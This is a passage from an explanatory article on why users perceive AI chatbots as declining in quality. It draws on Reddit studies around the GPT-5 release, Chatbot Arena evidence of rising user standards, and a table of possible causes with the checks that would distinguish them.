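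Posts on social media have a similar bias, because people write about what surprises or upsets them. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. About 3 percent mentioned a recent decline in quality. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 27.2 percent expressed anger at a version of the product, objected to losing GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. At least 30.5 percent of those posts involved emotional support or attachment. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that the share of Reddit posts describing worse performance rose by 9.3 percentage points after the GPT-5 release.

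GPT-5 was announced as a new model, so these complaints are not evidence about small, hidden updates. Some users complained about losing a familiar personality, which can matter a great deal to them but does not show that the new model was less capable.

A model can also seem worse because its novelty fades and users start to notice faults they had missed, as OpenAI's Peter Welinder suggested in 2023. Or users may start giving it harder tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 95 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from 10 to 40 percent, the overall success rate falls from 90.5 to 77 percent, although the model has not changed.

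*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence that people's standards rise. It uses 1.26 million votes on models whose versions had not changed, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena. On this website, people compare answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them. They can choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad.

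For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. It still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-message English prompts, so harder requests did not seem to explain the trend. Individual voters became harsher about the same pair of models, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

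When voters did choose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Their idea of an acceptable answer had changed, but they were still as good at telling which model was better. A blind comparison of the old and new versions is therefore better evidence of decline than falling satisfaction with the current version.

The study's data did not include the text of the prompts, so the researchers could not rule out every change in what people asked. The study also ended in August 2024, before the current models existed. Even when standards are rising, a particular complaint can still be correct, as in the two cases at Anthropic.

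### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can operate at once and produce the same complaint. For each cause, the table lists an observation that would help distinguish it from the others and who could make that observation. Many of the checks require requests and answers saved before the suspected decline.

| Possible cause | Observation that would single it out | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
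| Damage that builds up through repeated preference training | With the same software and the best available prompts, each version trained from the last scores lower on hard tasks, while versions restarted from the base model do not | The developer |
| One badly judged training update | Scores fall at a single release, better prompts do not restore them, and returning to the old weights does | The developer, or outsiders if both versions are still available |
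| A habit changed by training | The new version does worse with the old prompt but matches the old version when the prompt states the method and format | Anyone with access to both versions |
| New hidden instructions or default settings | The app gets worse, but the same model version performs as before through the API | Programmers who know which version the app uses |
| A server fault | Identical requests to the same version fail more often on certain servers or chips | The developer |
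| A compressed or substituted model | Responses match those of a compressed or different model better than those of the original | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise mainly the developer |
| Harder use | Saved requests still get equally good answers, while newer and harder ones fail | Users who kept their old requests |
| Fading novelty or rising standards | Blind ratings of an unchanged model fall, while its test scores and its results against other unchanged models stay level | Researchers with access to fixed versions |
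| Self-selection in a poll | A random sample of users reports a decline much less often than the people who chose to vote | Survey researchers |
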